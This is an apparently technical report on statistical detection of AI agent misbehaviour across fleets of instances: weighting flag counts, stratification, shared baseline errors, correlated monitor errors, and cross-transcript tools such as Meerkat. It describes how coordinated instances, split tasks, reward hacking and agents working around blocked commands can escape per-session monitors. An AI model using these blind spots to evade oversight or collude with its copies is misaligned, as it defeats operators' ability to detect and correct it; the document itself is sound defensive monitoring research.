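Particle physicists use this statistic to combine searches for new particles, each with its own expected signal and background. *The Standard Model Higgs boson search at LEP* describes how four experiments pooled their candidate events with these weights. Junk points out in *Confidence Level Computation for Combining Searches with Small Statistics* that an analyst can add the counts of searches with the same signal-to-background ratio without losing information.

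Unequal workloads alone therefore do not make the total count less effective. An instance that runs 19 times as many sessions as another has 19 times as many false flags and, if misbehaviour is equally likely in every session, 19 times as many true ones. The ratio sᵢ/bᵢ is then the same for every instance, and so is the weight. Weighting matters when the monitor's false-positive rate differs between kinds of work, or when misbehaviour is more common in some kinds than in others.

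Suppose 10,000 instances run 100 sessions each. Half of the instances do noisy work, where the monitor flags 1.9% of benign sessions, so each of these instances has 1.9 expected flags. The other half do quiet work and have 0.1 expected flags each. Misbehaviour adds 0.02 expected flags to every instance.

Under the null, the fleet total has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The excess is 200 flags, or 2.0 standard deviations, so a test of size 1% has a power of about 37%. If the operator ignores the noisy half, the expected total is 500, with a standard deviation of 22.4. The excess falls to 100 flags, but that is 4.5 standard deviations, so the power rises to about 97%.

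A weighted sum does slightly better still. *A Comprehensive Search for Dark Matter Annihilation in Dwarf Galaxies* (2014) derives the weights from the Neyman–Pearson lemma and also from a simpler argument. If each flag on instance i has weight wᵢ, misbehaviour raises the weighted sum by Σ wᵢsᵢ, and the standard deviation under the null is √(Σ wᵢ²bᵢ). The ratio of the two is largest when wᵢ = sᵢ/bᵢ, and its value is then

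√(Σ sᵢ²/bᵢ)

For small excesses, ln(1 + sᵢ/bᵢ) is close to sᵢ/bᵢ, so the two arguments agree. In the example, the quiet half contributes 20 to the sum under the square root and the noisy half about 1.05, which gives 4.6 standard deviations and a power of about 98%. A flag from the noisy half still carries some information, but it gets about a nineteenth of the weight of a flag from the quiet half.

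The operator does not need to know how common the misbehaviour is, because doubling every sᵢ doubles every weight and leaves the test unchanged. *Sensitivity optimization of multichannel searches for new signals* (2020) derives the same weights from how fast the log-likelihood rises as a signal first appears. However, the operator must know how the excess would be distributed between instances. The table compares the example with an alternative in which every instance's flag rate rises by 2%. Both add 200 flags to the fleet.

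| Statistic | 0.02 extra flags on each instance | 2% more flags on each instance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Flags weighted by 1/√bᵢ | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Flags weighted by 1/bᵢ | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Quiet half only | 4.5 | 0.4 |

The figures show the signal in standard deviations. The best weights for one alternative lose more than half the signal under the other. Weighting by 1/√bᵢ gives the sum of standardised counts that Arias-Castro and Wang studied. It is a reasonable compromise for an operator who doesn't know which alternative to expect.

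The optimal weights are sensitive to errors in the baseline when it is close to zero. Suppose one kind of work has produced hardly any false flags, so the operator sets its baseline at 0.0001 per instance. With sᵢ at 0.02, one flag there counts as much as 29 flags on ordinary quiet instances. If the true baseline is 0.01, such flags are a hundred times more common than the operator thinks, and they will cause false alarms. *Computation of Confidence Levels for Exclusion or Discovery of a Signal* reports that a single candidate event visibly distorted an earlier combination of Higgs searches in this way, and recommends a weight that levels off. One such weight is sᵢ/(sᵢ + bᵢ), which never exceeds 1 and would count the same flag as much as six flags on ordinary quiet instances.

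Per-instance tests need a similar correction. An instance with 1.9 expected flags needs 12 actual flags before its p-value falls below one in a million, while an instance with 0.1 expected flags needs five. If the bad instance in Case B did noisy work and had the same number of excess flags, the test's power would fall from 97% to about 52%. Higher criticism also loses its optimality when some units have more data than others. *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (Chan, 2023) shows that restricting the test to the units with more data restores its optimality.

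### When the mix of work changes

The fleet's overall flag rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of work, so it can change when only the mix of work changes. It can even move in the opposite direction from every rate it averages, which is called *Simpson's paradox*. The table starts with the fleet above and changes both the flag rates and the share of noisy sessions.

| | Quiet work | Noisy work | Share of noisy sessions | Whole fleet |
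|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fleet | 0.100% | 1.900% | 50% | 1.000% |
| Both rates fall by 5% | 0.095% | 1.805% | 60% | 1.121% |
| Both rates rise by 20% | 0.120% | 2.280% | 40% | 0.984% |

In the second row the agent has improved at everything, but the fleet has 1,210 more flags across a million sessions, enough to trigger any sensible alarm. In the third row the agent has become worse at everything, and the fleet total has fallen. Even a rise of one percentage point in the share of noisy sessions adds 180 flags, almost as many as misbehaviour added in the weighting example.

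Real traffic varies enough for this to matter in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used language-model graders to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and its successor. OpenAI also changed the models' system prompts during those periods, so the mix of conversations cannot account for all of the variation. To isolate the effect of the mix better, the researchers had one model, GPT-5.4, respond to conversations from two different periods. The measured rate of a category differed by up to a factor of 2.5, though some of that is presumably chance, since the rarest categories occur about once in 100,000 responses.

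*Stratification* removes the effect of the mix of work. The operator sorts sessions by kind of work, multiplies the number of each kind by its baseline flag rate, and adds the results to get the expected number of flags for the current mix. For the second row of the table, 11,800 flags were expected and 11,210 observed, which shows the improvement. For the third row, 8,200 were expected and 9,840 observed, an excess of 18 standard deviations.

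The operator has to estimate each kind's baseline from past records, which reduces the test's power. If the records cover as many sessions as the test period, the difference between the two counts has twice the variance of one count, and the signal in Case A falls from 3.2 standard deviations to 2.2. If they cover four times as many sessions as the test period, the signal is 2.8 standard deviations.

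Finer categories cause another problem. If the operator divided the running example into 2,000 equally common kinds of work, each kind would have 0.5 expected flags in a ten-day record. About 61% of the kinds would have no flags, so the operator would estimate their baselines as zero and give the next flag in any of them infinite weight. Merging categories that have similar false-positive rates avoids this and loses little, for the reason Junk gives.

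Some categories can also hide misbehaviour. An agent that keeps looking for ways around a blocked command will have unusually long sessions. If the operator compares long sessions only with other long sessions, which have a higher flag rate anyway, they lose part of the evidence. It is safer to define categories by things settled before the agent starts work, such as the customer, the task and the tools available.

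### Differences the operator has not recorded

Stratification corrects only for differences the operator has recorded. Unrecorded differences make the counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. If the operator of the fleet above didn't know that some work was noisy, the counts would have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.81. Even without any misbehaviour in the fleet, the dispersion test statistic, which compares these two numbers, would be more than 50 standard deviations above its expected value.

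Statisticians have the same difficulty when they look for hospitals with unusually bad results. They use *funnel plots*, which show each hospital's result against its number of patients, with limits that narrow as the number grows. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* applies the method to 41 hospitals. Several fell outside the limits at first, but the variance was 4.39 times what chance would produce, a ratio called the overdispersion factor. After correction for overdispersion, only one hospital looked worse than expected and one looked better.

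The correction widens the limits for every unit, which can conceal real problems. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive-care units from 2013 to 2023, found that systematic differences in mortality may remain among units inside the widened limits. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* therefore recommends looking for the missing explanation first and using statistical correction only as a last resort. If no explanation turns up, the analyst can treat each unit's true rate as a random draw around the average. *Variation in diagnostic test requests and outcomes* does this for blood tests at general practices, following a method from the statistician David Spiegelhalter.

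In a fleet, this kind of variation raises the false-alarm probability far more for separate tests than for a test on the total. If each benign instance's expected count is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, the rule that raises an alarm at five flags on any instance has a false-alarm probability of 6%, up from 0.08%, because a few benign instances have several times the average rate. The rule that raises an alarm at 1,075 flags across the fleet goes only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, because high and low instances largely cancel in the sum.

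### Contexts that differ in how often they produce misbehaviour

The tendency to misbehave also varies, often by much more than the false-positive rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the probability that a model's response to it shows a given behaviour. For many queries, this probability is small but not zero.

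Rewording a harmful request can greatly change how likely a model is to comply, even when the new wording isn't meant to trick it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded about 300 harmful requests in this way, 25 times each. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would comply went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

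Jones and colleagues wanted to predict the worst elicitation probability among a very large number of queries from a small sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it. To predict the worst of 100,000 queries, the forecaster reads off the score that only 1 query in 100,000 should exceed.

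To test this, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, the researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful answer, because it takes much less computation to calculate.

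The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. In a separate test, 100,000 system prompts gave the model different jobs and personalities, and multiple-choice questions measured whether it would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average.

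Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with a direct estimate of the probability of any harmful answer, which needs a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that plain repetition would. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator that could be used in the same forecasts. A more basic limitation is that the forecasting method assumes queries after release come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic, where new data would keep correcting the forecast.

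Whether varying elicitation probabilities make the total count unreliable depends on how long an instance stays in one context. If every session draws its context independently at random, each has the same overall chance of misbehaviour, and the number of misbehaving sessions follows the same binomial distribution as it would if every context carried that chance.

Suppose 1 context in 10,000 makes the agent misbehave every time and the others never do. If each session has a new context, a million sessions include about 100 misbehaving ones, scattered across the fleet. A monitor that catches half of them adds about 50 flags. A test on the total count detects this increase 22% of the time, while separate tests on each instance almost never do. If each instance instead keeps one context for all its sessions, such as a customer's standing instructions, the fleet has one bad instance on average,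 with about 50 flags, and separate tests would be virtually certain to find it.

In either case, a test of 1,000 random contexts before release would have a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one.

Forecasts of elicitation probabilities could also supply the sᵢ in the optimal weights, and they needn't be very accurate. If all instances have the same baseline and the same excess, but the operator mistakenly gives half of them ten times the weight of the rest, the weighted sum keeps 77% of its signal. Errors in the baselines can do much more harm, especially if they are all in the same direction.

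### Errors that every instance shares

So far the operator has known the average baseline, even if individual instances strayed from it. Now suppose that the expected flag rate is uncertain by 5% across the whole fleet. The true benign total in Case A then has a standard deviation of 50 around 1,000, on top of the Poisson standard deviation of 31.6. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation is

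√(1,000 + 50²) ≈ 59

Case A's excess of 100 flags shrinks from 3.2 standard deviations to 1.7, which reduces the power of a test at the 1% significance level from 78% to about 27%.

A larger fleet hardly helps, because the excess and the shared error both grow in proportion to the number of instances. The signal therefore cannot exceed their ratio, which is 10%/5% = 2.

| Instances | Baseline known exactly | Baseline uncertain by 1% | Baseline uncertain by 5% |
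|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.6 | 9.5 | 2.00 |

If an operator ignores the shared error, collecting more data raises the false-alarm rate. With a cutoff of 1,075 flags, the rate in a healthy fleet is about 10% instead of 1%. After 100 days, with the cutoff recalculated for the longer period, it is about 32%. It approaches 50% as the data accumulate, because the cutoff gets closer to an expected value that is wrong.

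The ceiling is most restrictive for rare misbehaviour. A test with 1% size and 80% power needs a signal of about 3.2 standard deviations, so for Case A the baseline error must be below about 3.2%, even with unlimited data. If the agent misbehaves in 1 session in 100,000 and the monitor catches half of these, the flag rate rises by only 0.5%, and the operator must know the baseline to within about 0.16%. Detecting misbehaviour at this rate also requires 11 years of data, which would be useless without a baseline that precise.

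Correlation is another way to describe the same problem. Suppose that each instance's count has variance v and every pair of counts has correlation r. The variance of the total is the sum of the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances:

nv + n(n − 1)rv = nv × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The factor in brackets is the increase over independent counts. Dividing n by it gives the *effective* number of instances, the number of independent instances that would fix the average equally well:

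n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

When r is 0.001, a fleet of 10,000 instances is equivalent to about 909 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no fleet with this correlation can be equivalent to more than 1,000 independent instances.

A correlation of 0.001 is far too small to notice by comparing two instances. In the running example, it corresponds to a shared error of about 10% in the baseline. The 5% error above corresponds to a correlation of only 0.00025, but still reduces the effective size of the fleet from 10,000 instances to about 2,860.

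Shared errors have little effect on separate tests. Suppose the benign flag rate is 50% higher than the operator thinks, so that a benign instance has 0.15 expected flags instead of 0.1. The five-flag rule still has a false-alarm probability of only about 0.6%, because a benign instance remains very unlikely to reach five flags. An operator who is unsure of the baseline can therefore trust an alarm from a single extreme instance more than an alarm from the fleet total.

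### Why one monitor's false alarms move together

Copies of one model phrase things in similar ways, and a single monitor usually checks them all. If a new version of an agent starts to write that it is "bypassing" a cache when it skips one, a monitor that associates the word with evasion will flag harmless sessions on every instance in the same week. A change to the monitor's prompt, or a new internal tool with an alarming name, could do the same. The counts would look much like those from a single trigger that set off misbehaviour everywhere at once.

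One response is to add monitors built on other models, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Experiments on language-model judges, which grade other models' output much as a monitor does, suggest that the benefit is limited. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

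In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided how one sentence bears on another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

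The most accurate models may also be the most likely to share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges based on small open-weight models, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate judges, based on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. Pairs that combined a leading model with a small one had a correlation of only 0.07. But a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three accurate judges alone, so greater independence doesn't always make up for lower individual accuracy.

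Hossain and colleagues also show how shared errors distort a significance test. They compared two sets of responses using ten judges and 100 pairs. In one subject area, the difference was significant in 79% of trials when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. Similarly, ten monitors' verdicts on the same session count as one observation.

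A different type of judge might not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make grading decisions and found that the two types tended to make the same errors. The data could not distinguish between several possible causes, including unstated conventions in the grading rules and disagreement among the human raters.

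These correlations describe different judges' errors on the same item, whereas the r in the fleet formula describes one monitor's errors on different instances. They are still relevant to an operator who hopes that a second monitor will reduce a shared error. If two monitors each had a baseline uncertain by 5%, and those errors had a correlation of 0.56, averaging the two would reduce the uncertainty only to 4.4%. Case A's ceiling would rise from 2.0 standard deviations to about 2.3.

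### Removing a shared error

Comparing each instance's flag rate with its peers' cancels out any change that multiplies all the rates equally. If a monitor update doubles every instance's flags, an instance that had five times its peers' average will still have about five times the average. The comparison works best among instances doing the same kind of work.

Peer comparison cannot detect misbehaviour that all the peers share. In Case A, each instance looks as normal as before. Misbehaviour shared by only some instances is partly hidden. If 30% of the instances misbehave equally, they raise the average they are compared with, so each appears to have only 70% of its real excess.

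A *concurrent control group* can reveal a change that affects every updated instance. When the operator releases a new version of the agent, a random part of the fleet keeps the old version, and the same monitor checks both groups over the same period. A change in the monitor or in customers' habits affects both groups, so it cancels out when they are compared.

Using controls makes the comparison noisier. With half of the running example's fleet as controls, Case A's signal after ten days is 1.6 standard deviations instead of 3.2, and the operator needs about 40 days for 80% power. With a tenth as controls, it takes about 112 days. But the signal grows without limit as data accumulates. The comparison will not reveal flaws the old version already had, and a new version that merely writes differently may draw more false flags than the old one.

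Astronomers can use nearby sky as a control group. *A Comprehensive Search for Dark Matter Annihilation in Dwarf Galaxies* measures the background for each galaxy in thousands of small, overlapping patches of sky around it, and takes the distribution of the test statistic from those patches, so that it includes any correlations in the background. The false-alarm rate is right even if the weights are poor, provided that the same processes produce the background in the patches and in front of the galaxy. An operator could similarly take the distribution from groups of instances that have no access to whatever the suspected misbehaviour requires.

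The operator can also run the monitor on *reference sessions* known to be benign. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for finding judges' shared mistakes, and they used about 1,200. That is enough for judges that are wrong 10% or 40% of the time, but a monitor with a baseline flag rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce only about one false flag on such a set. The operator needs about 1,000 false flags to estimate that rate to within 3.2%, which requires about a million reference sessions. If people had to confirm that each session was benign, the work would take almost 400 years at the 50 transcripts a week that Anthropic's reviewers read.

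Checking a monitor update takes much less work. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same ordinary sessions and looks at the verdicts that changed. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all of those changes are in benign sessions, so the operator doesn't have to establish which sessions were benign. This comparison measures the effect of the update but not of a change in how the agents write.

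Another option is to simulate a release before it happens. Williams and colleagues take conversations with an existing model and have the new model write the next response, which keeps the mix of conversations fixed. Their forecasts from recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. In one behaviour, the model used a web browser as a calculator and behaved as though it had run a search. The forecast for this was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2, probably because the simulation did not generate responses through the same software pipeline as the live service. Such forecasts can warn of many large changes, but a test for a 10% rise needs a far more accurate baseline.

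Finally, the operator can estimate the shared error and the misbehaviour from the same data, if their effects would vary differently across kinds of work. Junk's method allows for an uncertain baseline by averaging over its possible values, separately for each search. When several searches share an uncertainty, *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (2010) includes a common parameter in all their likelihoods and fits them together.

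Suppose that, in the fleet with quiet and noisy halves, an unknown factor multiplies every baseline and misbehaviour again adds 0.02 flags to each instance. The noisy half has about 9,600 flags, nearly all of them false, so the operator can estimate the factor from it quite precisely. Dividing 9,600 by 19 gives a prediction of about 505 flags for the quiet half, which has about 600. The signal is 4.1 standard deviations, only a little below the 4.6 with an exactly known baseline. This method requires the factor to be the same for both kinds of work. It also fails completely in Case A, where misbehaviour raises every flag rate by the same proportion and so changes the counts exactly as an error in the baseline would.

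## Evidence that appears only when instances are read together

The tests so far all use evidence within individual records, either far too many flags on one instance or slightly too many on many instances. Misbehaviour can also show up only in how records relate to each other, while every record looks normal on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. A typical prompt asked for expert data analysis, which would not look suspicious from a single account, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

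The culprits there were customers, not the agent, as in much of the published research. The statistics would be the same if copies of an agent split a forbidden task among themselves.

### Two coins that always agree

Suppose two instances each make m harmless choices between two options, such as which of two equally good file names to use. Under the null, all the choices are independent, fair coin flips. Under the alternative, each instance's flips are still fair, but the two instances always make the same choice.

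An operator who reads only one instance will see any given sequence of flips with probability 1/2^m under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible record. If T(x) is the probability that a test raises an alarm on record x, then

power = Σ T(x) p₁(x) = Σ T(x) p₀(x) = size

because p₁ and p₀ are the same. A test of size 1% has a power of 1%, even with a billion flips.

An operator can distinguish the two hypotheses by reading both records together. Under the null, every pair of sequences has probability 1/4^m. Under the alternative, each matching pair has probability 1/2^m and any other pair is impossible. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2^m if the records match and 0 if they don't. Two independent instances match on their first seven flips once in 128 times, so a test that raises an alarm when those flips match has a size of 0.8% and a power of 100%.

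Adding up separate suspicion scores does not achieve this. The best score for a record read alone is its likelihood ratio, which is always 1 here, so the total is constant. If the monitor instead scores each instance by its number of heads, the expected total is m under both hypotheses. Agreement only raises the variance of the total from m/2 to m, because the two counts rise and fall together. With many flips, a test that raises an alarm at a high total and has a 1% false-alarm rate detects agreement about 5% of the time, and more flips do not improve this.

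### What a short summary loses

Information theorists study a version of this problem in which a receiver has one record in full but only a compressed description of the other. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (Wu and Watanabe, 2026) analyses the case where the records are independent under the null and dependent under the alternative. As in the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the aim is to find how fast the probability of a miss can fall as the records get longer.

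If the two instances agree 75% of the time instead of always, and the operator has both full records, the probability of a miss falls roughly as exp(−0.144m), where 0.144 is the relative entropy between agreement rates of 50% and 75%. Copying only half of one record halves that exponent. Wu and Watanabe derive the best possible exponent for any given description length, and show that for some distributions a well-chosen description does better than a partial copy.

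The formula is simpler for the reverse problem, where the records are dependent under the null and independent under the alternative. Wu and Watanabe credit it to Ahlswede and Csiszár. If X is the compressed record, Y the full one and U the description of X, the best exponent is

E(R) = max I(U; Y), over all descriptions with I(U; X) ≤ R

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and R is the maximum description length per flip. Within that limit, the best description keeps whatever in X is most informative about Y.

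A suspicion score describes a record with one number, however long the record is. *On Binary Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2018) states that if each record on its own has the same distribution under both hypotheses, errors cannot fall exponentially when the length of the description per observation shrinks to zero. Perfect agreement between records is an exception, because comparing the first seven flips is enough to detect it. But agents working on different parts of one task are unlikely to produce identical transcripts. An operator who wants to detect such cooperation should therefore keep the transcripts, or at least summaries of what each instance did, as well as the scores.

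### The cost of searching

The operator usually doesn't know which instances to compare. A fleet of 10,000 has 49,995,000 pairs. If every pair is equally likely to be the guilty one, the fleet's likelihood ratio is the average of the ratios for all N pairs. If A of them match on all m flips, it is

2^m × A / N

so the best test counts matching pairs. With 20 flips per instance, about 48 pairs match by chance and one more would be unremarkable. With 33 flips, the expected number of chance matches is 0.006, and a single match favours the alternative by 172 to 1.

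Searching every pair therefore takes 33 flips per instance, compared with seven for a known pair. This is a correction for multiple tests, like Bonferroni's, and it requires little extra data because the number of flips grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (2012) finds the same pattern for normally distributed measurements. A test can detect a fixed correlation between two of n variables once the number of observations of each variable grows faster than log n.

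Checking instances in pairs can miss patterns that involve three or more. Suppose two instances each flip a fair coin, and a third reports heads exactly when the first two agree. Any two of the three look independent, so the pattern appears only when the operator reads all three. Similar patterns exist for groups of any size. The table shows how much data and time a search for them would take in a fleet of 10,000 instances, if the test has a false-positive rate of 1% and checking each group takes one second.

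| Instances in the group | Number of possible groups | Flips needed per instance | Time to check every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 million | 33 | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 167 billion | 44 | 5,300 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 77 | 44 trillion years |

A computer can compare two short strings of flips in far less than a second, but a language model may take longer to read two transcripts. The main obstacle is therefore the number of comparisons, not the amount of data.

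An operator can find exact matches without comparing every pair of records by sorting them, which puts identical ones next to each other. Partial agreement is harder to find. Alman (2018), in *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem*, considers n random sequences of coin flips, two of which are correlated. Comparing every pair takes time proportional to n². *Locality-sensitive hashing*, which tends to put similar records in the same bucket, is faster, but its advantage disappears as the correlation weakens.

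Alman instead divides the records into n^(2/3) groups and combines the records in each group into a few vectors. The product of two groups' vectors is large if each group contains one of the two correlated records. Fast matrix multiplication computes all these products together. With the multiplication methods of 2018, the running time is about n^1.58 for any fixed correlation, however weak.

If enough instances are involved, the operator doesn't need to search for the group they form. *Detection of correlations* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2012) considers one normally distributed measurement from each of n sources and tests whether an unknown group of k sources has a common correlation ρ. Correlated measurements tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction, so the variance of the sum of all n measurements rises from n to n + ρk(k − 1). When k is much larger than √n, a test on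 the square of this sum is close to optimal, and a test that searches for the most suspicious group is clearly worse.

With n = 10,000 instances, √n is 100. If the correlation within a group is 0.5, a test on the squared sum with a 1% false-positive rate detects a group of 1,000 about 72% of the time, but a group of 100 only 3.5% of the time. When the group size k is much smaller than √n, no test that uses a single measurement per instance is reliable unless the correlation is very close to 1.

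These calculations assume that benign instances are independent, but copies of one model may well choose the same file name for innocent reasons. If benign copies agreed on 90% of their choices, two of them would match on seven choices 48% of the time. The operator would then need 44 matching choices to test a known pair and 212 to search every pair. A test for suspicious agreement therefore also needs a baseline, preferably from instances doing the same kind of work.

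### Meerkat

Practical systems narrow the search by grouping similar sessions before reading them closely. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Meerkat. It looks for *witness sets*, groups of transcripts that together show a violation even if none does alone.

Meerkat converts each transcript into a vector representing its content, then arranges the vectors in a hierarchy of clusters. A language-model agent receives the clusters and a plain-language description of the violation. It chooses which clusters to inspect, compares transcripts, proposes witness sets, and scores how likely each transcript is to belong to one.

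Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on eight sources of data. Two contain misuse campaigns in cybersecurity and biology, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. Each of these two has 50 collections of transcripts, and each collection includes six requests from one campaign among as many as 600 transcripts. A collection of 600 has about 63 trillion possible groups of six. Three other sources, with 200 collections of 10 to 100 transcripts each, cover sabotage and *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to pass a test. The remaining three contain real evaluation runs, in collections of 3 to 364 transcripts.

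The main measure is *average precision*, which is 1 if all the harmful transcripts are at the top of the ranking. A random ranking of 600 transcripts, six of them harmful, scores about 0.02. The table gives the results for misuse campaigns with the model Qwen3.5.

| Collection | Monitor that reads each transcript alone | Agent without clusters | Meerkat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, about 120 transcripts | 0.125 | 0.632 | 0.837 |
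| Cybersecurity, about 600 transcripts | 0.011 | 0.456 | 0.098 |
| Biology, about 120 transcripts | 0.054 | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| Biology, about 600 transcripts | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.142 |

In the larger biology collections, the monitor that reads each transcript separately did no better than chance, as the coin example would suggest, while Meerkat scored 0.142. An agent that received the same transcripts without clusters scored 0.138, so nearly all of the improvement came from reading transcripts together. In the larger cybersecurity collections, clustering made results much worse with Qwen3.5 but raised the score from 0.136 to 0.297 with GPT-5.4-mini.

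In Stein and colleagues' full results, Meerkat had the best score in four of the eight combinations of field, collection size and model. These results do not support their claim that Meerkat outperforms both separate monitors and unaided agents in every setting. With GPT-5.4-mini, no method scored above 0.02 on the larger biology collections.

Reading transcripts together helps less with reward hacking, because a transcript of an agent cheating usually contains the evidence itself. Meerkat with Qwen3.5 raised average precision from 0.793 to 0.887 on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, in collections of 100 transcripts, but lowered it from 0.521 to 0.481 on the TRACE benchmark. The separate monitor's highest score perfectly ranked ImpossibleBench collections of that size on the simpler question of whether they contained any cheating, and Meerkat's ranking was slightly worse. On sabotage, Meerkat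 scored 0.86 and the separate monitor 0.84.

In real evaluation runs on the cybersecurity benchmark CyBench, Meerkat found cheating in 16 transcripts, or 3.4% of the successful runs, about four times as much as earlier audits. It also found that the top entry on a leaderboard for coding agents had supplied its agent with answers. Many of these transcripts would probably have revealed the cheating on their own, so the findings are weak evidence that comparing transcripts was necessary.

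More computation seems to help in the hardest cases. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 on one large cybersecurity collection, ten times at each of four levels of effort, and counted a run as successful if it ranked the harmful transcripts better than chance. One run in ten succeeded at the lowest level and five in ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. If effort had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise about 14% of the time. Thirteen runs at the lowest level would use about as many reasoning tokens as one at the highest and would have a 75% chance of including at least one success, although the operator would still have to recognise which run it was.

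### Monitoring across accounts

Meerkat searches stored transcripts, so it may find an attack too late to stop it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares sessions from different accounts as they happen. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into a vector, compares it with the centres of existing clusters, and either adds it to a similar cluster or starts a new one. The system keeps the most suspicious earlier requests in each cluster. If these are suspicious enough together, or if the new request has a high score, a language model reads the related requests and decides whether to block the new one.

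Comparing a request with cluster centres takes far less work than comparing it with every earlier transcript. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because it rarely calls the second model.

Clustering can make weak evidence much stronger. Suppose 10,000 sessions have normally distributed scores, and five related sessions each score two standard deviations above the benign average. About 230 benign sessions would score at least that high, so none of the five stands out. They raise the total for all 10,000 sessions by only 0.1 of that total's standard deviation. If the five are in one cluster of 20, they raise that cluster's total by 2.2 of its standard deviations. With 500 such clusters, a cutoff at that level would catch the group about half the time and send about six benign clusters for review. A language model could read that many, though there would be too many false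 alarms to treat every flagged cluster as a confirmed attack.

Brown and colleagues' trigger adds the k largest scores in a cluster and compares the sum with a threshold. It also requires k earlier requests above a minimum score. The sum ranges from the maximum score, when k is 1, to the total, when k is the size of the cluster. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review, while ordinary requests contribute nothing, even in large numbers.

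The trigger still relies on the individual scores, so it would miss a campaign whose requests each looked exactly like benign ones, as in the coin example. The second model could detect the relationship between the requests, but only if something else prompted it to read them.

Brown and colleagues tested the system by mixing 50 cybersecurity attacks into benign traffic, and repeated the test five times with different benign sessions. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of benign conversations in which the monitor blocked something.

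| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At 100 to 1, the improvement is equivalent to catching about five more attacks in 50. The false-positive rate is also high for routine use, and in the running example it would mean interrupting 14,700 benign sessions in ten days. At a more permissive setting, the new monitor caught 85% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the separate monitor when it caught as many. Brown and colleagues also report that the new monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier.

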